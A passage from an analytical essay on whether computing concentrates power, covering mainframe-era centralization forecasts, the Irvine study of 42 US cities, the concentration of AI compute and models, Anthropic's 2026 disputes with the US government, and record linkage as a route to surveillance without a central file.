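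Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, listed Leavitt and Whisler first among writers who thought computers would centralize organizations, though they noted that the literature by then contained the full range of opinions. *IT in the 1990s* cites dissenters including J. F. Burlingame, who wrote about information technology and decentralization in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1961. *The Impact of Computers on Management* treats Leavitt and Whisler's article as an example of extrapolating the rapid progress of the 1950s into the 1980s, and puts it beside a 1958 claim by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that computers were about to take on managerial judgement. Twenty-five years after Leavitt and Whisler's article appeared, researchers had still published little evidence that its forecast was right.

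### Who ran the company's mainframe

Central computers did give some people power over others. According to King, this tended to happen through the finance and accounting department, where most organizations put their first computer because payroll and bookkeeping involved large volumes of work and followed fixed rules. Computer-printed reports carried more authority than other reports. If another department objected to a new reporting requirement, finance could answer that the computer made it necessary.

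Then other departments wanted computing too. Grosch's law was a reason to make them share finance's machine, and sharing gave finance a reason to ask for more money and staff. The other departments had to follow finance's rules, and their computing jobs generally had lower priority. They complained, and in many organizations top managers responded by creating a separate data-processing department that reported to them.

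King says these departments were dominant from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s. They made it easier for executives to contain costs and decide how computing grew. But the specialists who ran the systems also gained influence, because they could use their technical knowledge to fend off demands from users and executives. Smaller departments that used the systems were even further from the people who decided whether to take on their work.

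King offers this as an illustrative history and doesn't count how many organizations followed it. Still, it shows a weakness in inferring who holds power from the hardware. One central computer could strengthen the finance department, then top management, then a new technical profession. Managers chose who would run the computer and could change that choice without moving it.

### Cheap machines, and the return to the centre

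Minicomputers weakened the case for sharing in the mid-1970s. They did somewhat less than a mainframe but cost far less, and a department could buy one in parts, each cheap enough for a fairly junior manager to approve without asking top management. The microprocessor then cut the price again. King notes that by 1980 a complete system with a processor, a disk drive, a terminal and a printer cost less than $6,000. Some departments bought computers without their executives or the central data-processing staff knowing.

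In 1985 *Grosch's law re-revisited* reported that Grosch's law still seemed to hold within groups of computers of similar size and power, but not between groups. A larger mainframe might still be better value than a smaller one, but not necessarily better value than a roomful of microcomputers. Two years later *Economies of scale in computing* concluded that computing had constant returns to scale, so twice the money bought twice the power. By that finding, the ten departments in the example above would get ten units whether or not they pooled their money.

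Grosch had defended his law against cheap small machines some years before these two studies. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, written about 25 years after he formulated the law, he argued that a $5,000 desktop machine would run out of numbers to work on in less than a second, and that adding disks, memory, printers and the software to manage them would raise its price above $5,000. He had a point about software. King cites Barry Boehm's estimate that hardware cost seven times as much as software in 1955, but that software would probably cost nine times as much as hardware by 1985. A department might therefore buy a cheap processor but be unable to afford to maintain its programs.

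By 1976, the end of Irwin's ten-year forecast for the computer utility, the public was not buying computation the way it bought electricity. Within a few years, people could buy whole computers instead.

*Centralization Momentum* describes how organizations have since alternated between centralizing and decentralizing their hardware. Departments bought their own systems until the late 1980s, when firms began to recentralize because the systems couldn't exchange data. In the early 1990s firms started to decentralize again, partly because they thought local units gave better service, and late in the decade they recentralized for security and reliable access to data. Cost still mattered, but firms were no longer centralizing simply because a big processor was a better buy.

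Kraemer and Dedrick (1997), in *Computing and Public Organizations*, describe a similar pattern in American public agencies, which tended to decentralize computing from the mid-1970s, then moved back towards centralization as they tried to control a growing mass of incompatible equipment. Most organizations kept a central computing unit even during the decentralizing years.

Cloud computing, in which customers rent processing in a supplier's data centres, is close to what Irwin described, although it came decades later than he expected. Walton College's *Who Should Control Your IT Systems?* reports that organizations still shift between central and decentralized control of IT as they adopt cloud computing and AI.

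### Power shifts in 42 American cities

Most of the early forecasters were guessing about what computers would do inside organizations. In the 1970s a group at the University of California, Irvine, studied the effects directly. *The interests served by technological reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979) used data collected in 1976 from 42 US cities with more than 50,000 people. All the cities had computers, and the researchers chose them to differ in how sophisticated their computing was and how they organized it.

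Officials in each city filled in questionnaires. Six investigators also did fieldwork, spending an average of three person-weeks in each city they visited. They interviewed officials, read records and wrote a case history of how the city used computing. They then used the case history to score whether computing had increased, decreased or not affected the influence of each type of official. Two investigators normally worked on each city, and they went back to the case history when they disagreed.

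Kraemer and Dutton compared five hypotheses about who would gain.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | City managers and other top administrators | Managers gained influence in about 27 per cent of cities |
| Technocratic | Planners trained in computer analysis | Planners also gained in about 27 per cent, but hardly used the systems that ran daily operations |
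| Old-style politics | Elected mayors and councils | Mayors gained in 19 per cent; councils gained in 5 per cent and lost in 20 per cent |
| Pluralistic | Managers, planners and politicians alike | All of them used computing, but one group's gains did not go with another's |
| Reinforcement | Whoever already controls the city government | Mayors tended to gain where mayors were strong, and managers where managers were |

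Computing had affected at least one official's relative influence in about 80 per cent of the cities, but the effects were generally modest. Officials made little use of data banks, which pooled facts about residents and the local economy and were the nearest local equivalent of the files that worried Congress. Each type of official used them routinely in only about a tenth of the cities. Systems holding data on a city's own staff and operations were more popular. Managers in about half the cities regularly used these to monitor departments, make decisions and document their positions.

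In cities where planners used computers heavily, managers and politicians tended to as well, which at first seemed to support the pluralistic hypothesis. But if all these groups were benefiting together, their influence should also have risen together, and it didn't. Different officials gained influence in different cities, so Kraemer and Dutton asked who had already been in charge in each city.

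Power tended to shift to the mayor in cities with a strong elected mayor, and to the manager in cities where a council appoints a professional manager. In larger cities, which had more independent departments, the departments and planners gained power while the top manager lost power. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that computing usually strengthened the existing pattern of power, an explanation they called reinforcement politics.

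Computing mostly served the people who already ran things, but across the 42 cities it favoured planners, managers and department heads over elected politicians. Kraemer and Dutton thought this reflected the success of earlier reformers who had strengthened professional administrators. This pattern is a small-scale version of the shift from elected to unelected officials that Gallagher predicted in 1967. Councils lost influence four times as often as they gained it, though in most cities their influence did not change, and the administrators' advantage partly predated the computer.

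There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Kraemer and Dutton defined a power shift as one person's gain in decision-making effectiveness at another's expense, yet they found gains in 54 per cent of cities and losses in 27 per cent. If about 80 per cent of cities saw any effect, hardly any can have had both a winner and a loser. The losers may have been people the researchers didn't score, such as junior staff, or the scores may partly have measured officials becoming better at their jobs. The sample is also small, since 27 per cent of 42 cities is about eleven. And, as the researchers acknowledged, they visited at one point in time to judge a change that had taken years.

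In a later survey, reported in *Computing Service*, Danziger, Kraemer and colleagues in the Irvine group questioned 1,869 computer users in 46 US city governments. Some got their computing services from a central unit and others from their own department. According to Kraemer and Dedrick, the two groups rated the quality of service almost identically. Danziger's team suspected that people who argued for central or departmental computing cared more about power and control than about service.

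### The case for reinforcement politics, and against it

The city studies were consistent with research elsewhere. Kraemer and Dutton cite Alan Westin, whose 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom* had done much to spread the alarm. Westin then studied computing in federal, state and local agencies and reported in 1972 that computers had consolidated governmental power rather than redistributed it. He saw no sign that information specialists were displacing traditional managers. Hoffman reached a similar conclusion about the Soviet Union in 1977. He thought the Communist Party's leaders would use computerized information to pursue their existing goals, although some observers had expected a technical elite to rise there.

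Countries also built computer systems that resembled their governments. Local computing was fragmented in the United States and fairly integrated in Germany and Scandinavia, although all had access to much the same technology.

*The dynamics of change in computing use* (King and Kraemer, 1986) explains why this might happen. New technology changes what people in an organization think is possible and what it costs. These people then choose among the possibilities according to their own interests, and the most influential have the most say. Organizations usually fit computers to their routines rather than the other way around.

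*The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* (Kling, 1996) reviews two decades of case studies in which rival coalitions in large organizations fought over computer projects. The projects often made some economic sense, but they also tended to strengthen their promoters, who often exaggerated the economic benefits.

If large computers did not centralize power by themselves, small ones should not have spread it by themselves. By the mid-1990s, a $1,200 portable computer had the computing power of a million-dollar mainframe from the 1960s. The forecaster John Naisbitt expected tiny firms to gain ground on very large ones. Kling agreed that small firms could do more than before, but noted that a firm selling millions of copies of anything soon needs a great many developers, marketers and accountants. Apple, for example, started with two people in a garage and employed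 about 16,000 in the 1990s.

David Kirkpatrick, a journalist at *Fortune*, wrote that software like Lotus Notes, which let colleagues share messages and documents, "spreads power far more widely than before" by giving junior staff information once restricted to their superiors. He expected people at the top to resist it. But when Wanda Orlikowski of MIT watched a large consulting firm introduce Notes, partners, whose jobs were secure, were among those most willing to use it. Junior consultants were competing for a few partnerships and didn't want to give away the expertise that might earn them one. The study covered only one firm in its first months with the program, but it shows that people don't necessarily share what they know just because they have a system for doing so.

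Reinforcement politics becomes circular if the only evidence that a group was in control is that it later benefited. Kraemer and Dutton largely avoided this by checking a city's form of government, which doesn't depend on who gained from computing. The idea also has trouble explaining newcomers such as King's data-processing specialists, who did not control organizations before the mainframe arrived but gained real influence because of it, even if Westin was probably right that they didn't replace the managers.

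In *Examining the Computing and Centralization Debate* (1991), Joey George and John King sorted the previous three decades of work into four positions: that computers centralize decisions, that they decentralize them, that they have no inherent effect, and that they reinforce the arrangements an organization already has. The evidence did not support a direct effect in either direction. George and King found reinforcement more convincing, but they gave more weight to the choices of managers, who can use computers either to centralize or to delegate. On this view, Leavitt and Whisler correctly saw that computers would make central control easier, but wrongly assumed that executives would always want it.

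### What location says about control

The location of the machines has some bearing on who controls them. Kraemer and Dedrick observe that managers often centralize control when they centralize equipment, and loosen it when they spread the equipment out. But some organizations combine central control with scattered machines. Formal authority can also differ from practice. Brookings' *Idea to retire decentralized IT governance* describes such a gap in American government generally, not only in its computing: central authorities exist at the federal, state and local levels, but individual departments largely carry out policy.

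Knowing that an organization had one large computer was therefore not enough to predict who would gain from it. A forecaster would have learned more from who approved purchases, whose jobs ran first, and who could change those rules. In the 42 cities, the form of government was a better predictor of who gained than the technology was. Computing still mattered because it gave people who were already influential another way to monitor subordinates and argue for their decisions.

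All this evidence concerns power inside organizations. Packard was mainly worried about the people outside, whose records were in the machines. A mayor and a city manager might compete over a computer that gave both of them more power over residents, and the city studies would not have detected that increase. Kraemer and Dutton pointed out that using a computer to send out utility bills had no obvious effect on the balance of power between managers, planners and politicians, but could have "very problematic and subtle implications" for the balance between a government and the public.

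## Does control of AI chips and models amount to political power?

Many warnings about AI start from its chips, as the older warnings started from the mainframe. The argument is that a few firms own most of the compute and so have the best models, that these firms then collect most of the money AI earns, and that the money and the models give them political power.

Forecasters in the mainframe era tended to skip from the first step of their argument to the last, and the city studies did not support their conclusion. The argument about AI may be sounder, but any one step can be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

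### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Ownership of AI compute is highly concentrated. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts each into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google owned the most, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself.

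These figures are partly guesswork because Nvidia discloses only that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI relies on analysts to divide that half among them. Still, a moderate error wouldn't change the overall pattern, and few organizations could afford to join the owners. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders put American companies' spending on data centres at about $750 billion for 2026.

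The owners are often not the users, however. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. (Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.)

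OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. King's distinction between where a computer is located and who controls it applies here, because Anthropic decides what the chips do in a building that xAI owns.

A cloud company still has some power over the AI developers that rent its computers. In 2025 the AI Now Institute described how Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing in return for 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and a commitment to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud. At that time, outside developers building on OpenAI's models had to go through Microsoft's cloud. By May 2026 OpenAI had also signed with Google and Amazon, and Amazon was offering OpenAI's models too. OpenAI no longer depended on a single cloud company, though it still depended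 on the big cloud companies as a group.

Use of compute could also become more concentrated. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching about 36 per cent after two years and 84 per cent after five.

That can't continue for long, because the two companies can't use more than 100% of it. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

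### How long a lead lasts

Owning more compute than its rivals has not guaranteed Google the best model. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind Anthropic and OpenAI at agentic coding, in which a model works through a long programming job largely by itself. This is partly because Google rents out much of its compute or uses it elsewhere, so DeepMind may have had no more than OpenAI.

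Anthropic is a better test. An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had about 70 per cent of OpenAI's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. A year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the top public model on a widely used index of AI performance. OpenAI had started the boom in 2022, so the leader can change, but the contenders all have enormous amounts of compute. A firm apparently needs a great deal of it to compete at all, though having the most doesn't guarantee first place.

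Firms without a frontier model can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

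Other measurements give different lags. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a closed model reached a given score to when an open-weight model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry found a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, so there may be no lag on some tasks.

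Prices also fall fast. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Small users therefore pay less each year for the same result, whoever owns the machine, whereas under Grosch's law they got cheap computing by sharing a big one.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the job. A firm that wants its invoices sorted may do fine with a model that is several months old. An intruder attacking a defended network needs something better than the defenders have, so a few months could decide the outcome. If progress speeds up, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a constant four-month lag will mean a growing gap in ability.

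### Where the money goes

The evidence that good models bring in money has become much stronger. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expects such growth to help Anthropic and OpenAI buy a larger share of the world's compute. Model revenue and control of compute can therefore reinforce each other. In 2025 the AI Now Institute described the industry as lacking a clear business model. Anthropic's sales now weigh against that description, although revenue isn't profit.

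Cheap competitors could still take much of this income. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By August, Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. That was twice what OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March, though the comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is five months more recent. If customers can switch to a much cheaper model that does the job, the frontier laboratories will have trouble charging a premium.

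The AI Now Institute thinks the big cloud companies would do well even then. They already sell the office software, search engines and advertising through which most people will encounter AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 per cent in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently expected cheaper AI to help companies that already had customers for it. Google can offer its Gemini model to everyone who uses its search engine, whether or not Gemini is the best model available.

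On this account, the companies' economic power comes largely from advantages they held before the AI boom, such as software contracts and audiences. This resembles the reinforcement politics of the city studies, in which computers strengthened the mayors and managers who already held power. The account also weakens any forecast based only on who trains the best model.

### Training, running and access

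"Control of a model" can mean control of its training, its weights, the chips that run it, or access to it. Training requires a very large cluster of chips, data and skilled researchers, but happens only once per model. It produces a file of numbers called weights. Running the model requires loading the weights onto chips, which then do some computation for every answer. Access is permission to send questions to a model that somebody else is running.

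Different organizations can hold each of these. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI has trained the model, Microsoft runs it, and the business has access as long as it keeps to the terms. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but, as Epoch AI notes, has no operational control over the chips Microsoft uses. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who can run the model and who has access to it. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, can't recall the copies people have downloaded, for example.

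Access to a model can also be partial. Anthropic says it built such strong safeguards into Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, that many users complained they were too broad. The safeguards limit what customers can do with the model in cybersecurity. Comparisons of public models can therefore understate the lead of people with unrestricted access.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it replies. Hadshar lists this as one reason power might spread, while the AI Now Institute argues that the method still depends on scale. They are looking at different points of control, since the cost of entry may fall while the advantage of owning many chips lasts longer.

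Suppose two organizations download the same open-weight model, and one has 100 chips while the other has 10,000. If the model gives its best answer almost at once, the organization with 10,000 chips gets more answers but not better ones. If answers improve with computation, it can use a hundred times as much computation on a hard question and get a better answer from the same weights. Publishing a model would then spread less power than if extra computation didn't improve its answers. A government that cut off somebody's supply of chips would also do more damage, because the loss would affect daily use as well as the next round of training.

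Computing might instead move from data centres to people's own devices. Schneier and Sanders point out that Chinese laboratories are making strong models smaller, that enthusiasts already run open-weight models on their own computers, and that Apple and Google support running models on phones. They suggest that the data-centre boom could resemble the fibre-optic bubble of the early 2000s. The AI Now Institute, however, expects cheaper AI to raise total use so much that demand for data centres keeps growing. Both could happen at once, with phones answering routine questions and data centres handling difficult ones.

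### Who can overrule the company?

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it, on national security grounds, to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched off both models for every customer that day because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026).

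Anthropic disputed the reasons. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the flaws found using this method were minor and that other public models could find them too. The letter gave no details, so this is only Anthropic's account. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

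The Commerce Department lifted the controls about three weeks later. By then a group of US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate government approval, so for a time officials had a say in who could use it. With only an order about access, and without seizing chips or copying weights, they overrode a company whose product had, by the company's own count, reached hundreds of millions of people.

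The other dispute began in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department, but Amodei refused to back down.

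Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won one court ruling so far. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a supply-chain-risk designation made under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. The judges wrote that such a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

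In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

ETV Bharat reports that the judges in the majority were worried because Anthropic writes restrictions into the model and could change them. Chip ownership plays no part in their reasoning as reported. Control over the restrictions is real power, since it let a private company refuse the Pentagon two uses of its product. But the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and make other companies stop using Claude in their Pentagon work.

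MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials who fear that the ruling lets any administration punish a company "that falls out of favor". If they are right, power is moving towards the executive branch, and a forecast based only on who owned the computers would have missed that shift.

A government can drop a supplier more easily when competitors sell something similar. The former officials cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, which is strong in cybersecurity, as an example of what a government could lose by excluding a supplier. If one company were years ahead and the armed forces depended on it, that loss might be too great to accept. Both disputes involve the same company and the same administration, so they are weak evidence about other countries or a future president.

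Smaller governments have less success. In Saline, a Michigan township of about 3,000 people, local officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and construction went ahead under a settlement. Schneier and Sanders add that the Trump administration has signalled it is willing to override state objections to such projects. The companies could overcome a township's opposition with the support of courts and a friendly federal government, but Anthropic had to obey a letter from that government.

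### Are data centres the right target?

Local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Schneier and Sanders support people's right to decide whether a data centre's benefits outweigh its harms, but worry that the debate over data centres obscures AI companies' wider influence. They think campaigns mostly stop speculative projects that might never have gone ahead, and that the companies can withstand losing many of them. The companies have more to gain from the income of whole industries, such as software, legal services and medicine.

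Schneier and Sanders are particularly concerned about money in politics. Political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary in 2026, in an argument over AI safety. Schneier and Sanders dismiss this argument as mostly marketing, because both companies profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful. They don't show that marketing is the motive, and a company can profit from a belief it sincerely holds. But their concern about influence doesn't depend on the motive, because a company that helps choose legislators can shape the rules for every data centre, including those it doesn't own.

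Advocates of compute governance, meaning rules about who may buy, own or use AI chips, reply that chips are a good target for legislators who want to restrain a powerful developer, whatever else gives the developer its power. Officials can count chips, and a laboratory that loses them can't easily find substitutes. Lobbying and persuasion are harder to measure, and anyone can quickly copy a published model.

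Export controls provide some evidence that control of AI chips amounts to political power. Chinese laboratories had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and in 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has postponed releases as a result. It estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

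But in the same period, American companies also made distillation harder, which is when a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. So it is unclear how much of any delay comes from the chips. Meanwhile, DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

Because of the rental loophole, an inspector could find every chip in a data centre and still not know which laboratory was using it. The regulator would also have to track contracts and customers, which would give it power over AI companies. Even Schneier and Sanders rely partly on hardware in their remedies. One of their proposals is a tax on AI computation, which a government could collect only if it could measure that computation. They also want publicly controlled AI and public financing of election campaigns, which address parts of the problem that counting chips would not.

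### Which forecasts supply the missing steps?

Some writing about AI still infers political outcomes from physical infrastructure. Teachout (2025), in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, compares the industry's infrastructure to geography, and recalls that flat, fertile land along the Hudson River led to large estates and then to hierarchical local government. The land made the estates possible, but small farmers could have worked the same soil, and tenant farming also needed property laws and people to enforce them.

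In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) observes that in each wave of computing since the 1970s, use spread quickly while production stayed concentrated, and he does not treat AI as simply centralizing or decentralizing. The pattern he describes fits the evidence on open-weight models and chip ownership fairly well. He sees the greatest risks in concentrated control of compute, data and platforms, but says little about how that control would become control over a government.

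Frey also treats Nvidia's share of the chip market as a sign that control over AI is centralized, but a seller of chips doesn't decide what its customers do with them. His forecast withstands this objection because it relies mainly on competitors being excluded.

The AI Now Institute explains more of how chips lead to economic power than any other source here. In its account, the cloud companies win if compute stays scarce, because they own it, and also if compute becomes cheap, because their costs fall. This gives the account a different weakness, since it is hard to think of a change in the hardware that would count against it.

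Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar address the last link most fully. They ask whose orders an AI system will obey, which owning a data centre doesn't settle, and they identify the people who would have to act and the safeguards that would have to fail. Hadshar's own scenario also describes how a technical lead could turn into political control.

Amodei ranks AI companies below governments as possible culprits, so his ranking does not equate control of hardware with political power, although his phrase about a country of geniuses in a data centre seems to. He published the ranking before his company's dispute with the Pentagon became public, and events since then have been consistent with it.

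*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, and traces how each moves between people, the state, businesses and AI systems. These distinctions are useful here because a company can have great economic power and still lack the authority to issue a binding order. The paper also counts some AI systems as actors in their own right, which is less helpful because it can draw attention away from the people who direct those systems.

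MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in detail how a small lead might become an overwhelming one, but they say less about who would control the result. They write as if the same argument applied to a country, a company or a person in the lead. For a company, the argument also requires that the company's own government can't or won't stop it.

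## Does surveillance need one central file?

Records about people, like chips and models, are a possible source of power over them. Mainframe-era critics pictured those records in one place. Kraus quotes the Daughters of the American Revolution, who warned in 1967 of "a single machine-age information reservoir", and a Pittsburgh newspaper that foresaw a "centralized electronic card file". If surveillance depended on such a file, keeping the file from being built would prevent the surveillance.

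Agencies can also conduct surveillance without a central file by leaving their records where they are and working out which ones belong to the same person. Statisticians call this record linkage. It lets an official combine what ten offices know about somebody. If linkage works well, banning the central file does little to limit surveillance.

### Three people who saw it early

Edgar Dunn came close to this view before the controversy began. In his December 1965 report to the Budget Bureau he wrote that "[r]ecord association is the paramount need". He thought that assembling records in a centre would not solve the access problem unless somebody also made the files usable together, and he listed matching records among the centre's jobs. Dunn recommended linkage because it would improve statistics, but it was also the mechanism that would matter most for surveillance.

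Paul Baran of RAND treated the same mechanism as a danger. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) reprints extracts from his July 1966 testimony, in which he prepared for a day when separate file systems would be "interconnected on a widespread basis". He wanted precise rules about who could query one system from another. He also wanted the computers to log the source of every request and alert a human operator if one source made an unusual number of inquiries across files.

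Congressman Frank Horton asked Baran whether it was technically possible to design a system that gave out only statistics. Baran answered that it might be, if you already knew every question you would ever want to ask, but that otherwise you had to keep the raw records. The economists had promised a purely statistical centre. Baran's answer shows why that promise would have been hard to keep, because the records needed for tables the centre had not yet planned could also be used in later investigations.

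In June 1968 *Look* magazine ran an article by Jack Star on existing data banks. According to Kraus, Star pointed out that agencies able to match one another's data had a de facto data centre, whether or not the government officially set one up. That year the Canadian economist T. J. Vander Noot found the uproar curious, because he thought the proposed centre raised no new privacy problem and only gathered the existing ones "into one large package". A Senate subcommittee that began counting in the early 1970s found 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals.

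Star's claim was somewhat premature. A de facto data centre existed only to the extent that matching worked, and the mismatched formats Dunn had complained about still hindered it.

### How two records become one person

Matching is hard because records of the same person often disagree, since people move house, change their names and make typing errors. Strangers also share surnames and birthdays. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two Canadian government statisticians, gave the standard method for weighing such evidence.

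The method compares two records field by field. For each field, it uses the probability *m* that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and the probability *u* that it agrees when they belong to different people. The pair gets log₂(*m*/*u*) points if the field agrees and log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) points, normally a negative number, if it disagrees. Each point doubles the odds that the records belong to one person. A clerk or a program adds up the points, links the pairs above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one. People check the pairs in between.

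Suppose that an agency compares a record from its own files with one in another agency's file, and that surname, birth date and sex agree but the address does not. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | Agrees | +9.89 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | Agrees | +14.57 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | Agrees | +0.99 |
| Address | 0.7 | 0.0001 | Disagrees | −1.74 |
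| Total | | | | +23.71 |

A total of 23.71 points means this pattern is about 13.7 million times as likely if the records belong to the same person as if they don't. If the other file covers 10 million people and includes the right person once, the odds before the comparison that any particular record is the right one are about 1 to 10 million. Multiplying those odds by 13.7 million gives odds of only 1.37 to 1 in favour, or a probability of about 58 per cent.

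Counting strangers gives the same answer. In a file of 10 million, the expected number of strangers who share the surname, birth date and sex is 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.00004 × 0.5, or 0.2, and nearly all of them live at a different address. The right person's record would also match on those three details but show a different address about 27 per cent of the time. So the chance that a record with this pattern is the right one is 0.27 out of 0.47, again about 58 per cent. An agency that acted on every such match would pick the wrong person in roughly four cases out of ten, even if the clerks made no typing errors.

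One more matching field can raise the odds sharply. If the address had agreed too, the odds would have been about 32,000 to 1. If the address still disagreed but both records held the same last four digits of a Social Security number (with *m* at 0.98 and *u* at 0.0001), they would have been about 13,000 to 1. A shared identity number therefore does most of what people in 1966 expected the central computer to do.

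The arithmetic also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it assumes fields agree or disagree independently of one another. Twins who live with their parents share a surname, birth date and address, and the simple sum counts all three as separate evidence of a match.

### Matching without a data centre

Federal agencies were soon matching files on a large scale. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare started Project Match, which compared lists of federal employees with state welfare rolls to find people who might be drawing benefits they weren't entitled to. Other agencies copied the idea. In *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that matching and networking were quickly producing a de facto national database covering most Americans. Star had written much the same in *Look* 18 years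 earlier.

Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended its 1974 privacy law to require a written agreement before agencies could disclose records for a matching programme. Congress also specified that nothing in the act authorized a national data bank that "combines, merges, or links" other agencies' information on individuals, or the direct linking of their computer systems. Legislators evidently no longer assumed that surveillance needed a single file. But not authorizing these practices is weaker than forbidding them, and in 2025 the government relied on other laws for its authority.

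### How Homeland Security connected its files to everyone else's

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system goes back to a 1986 law that told the federal government to let states check immigration status. States mostly used it to check people applying for public benefits, and from 2005 some also used it to check voters. Its reach was limited because an official had to look people up one at a time and normally had to supply a number issued by the immigration authorities, which most people born in the United States don't have.

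In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the department and the Social Security Administration agreed on 15 May to connect SAVE, the department's citizenship-checking system, to the Social Security master file, and the new version was running a week later. The master file holds names, Social Security numbers, dates and places of birth, deaths and a code for citizenship. The new version of SAVE covered people born in the United States, accepted Social Security numbers for searches, and let officials check a whole list at once.

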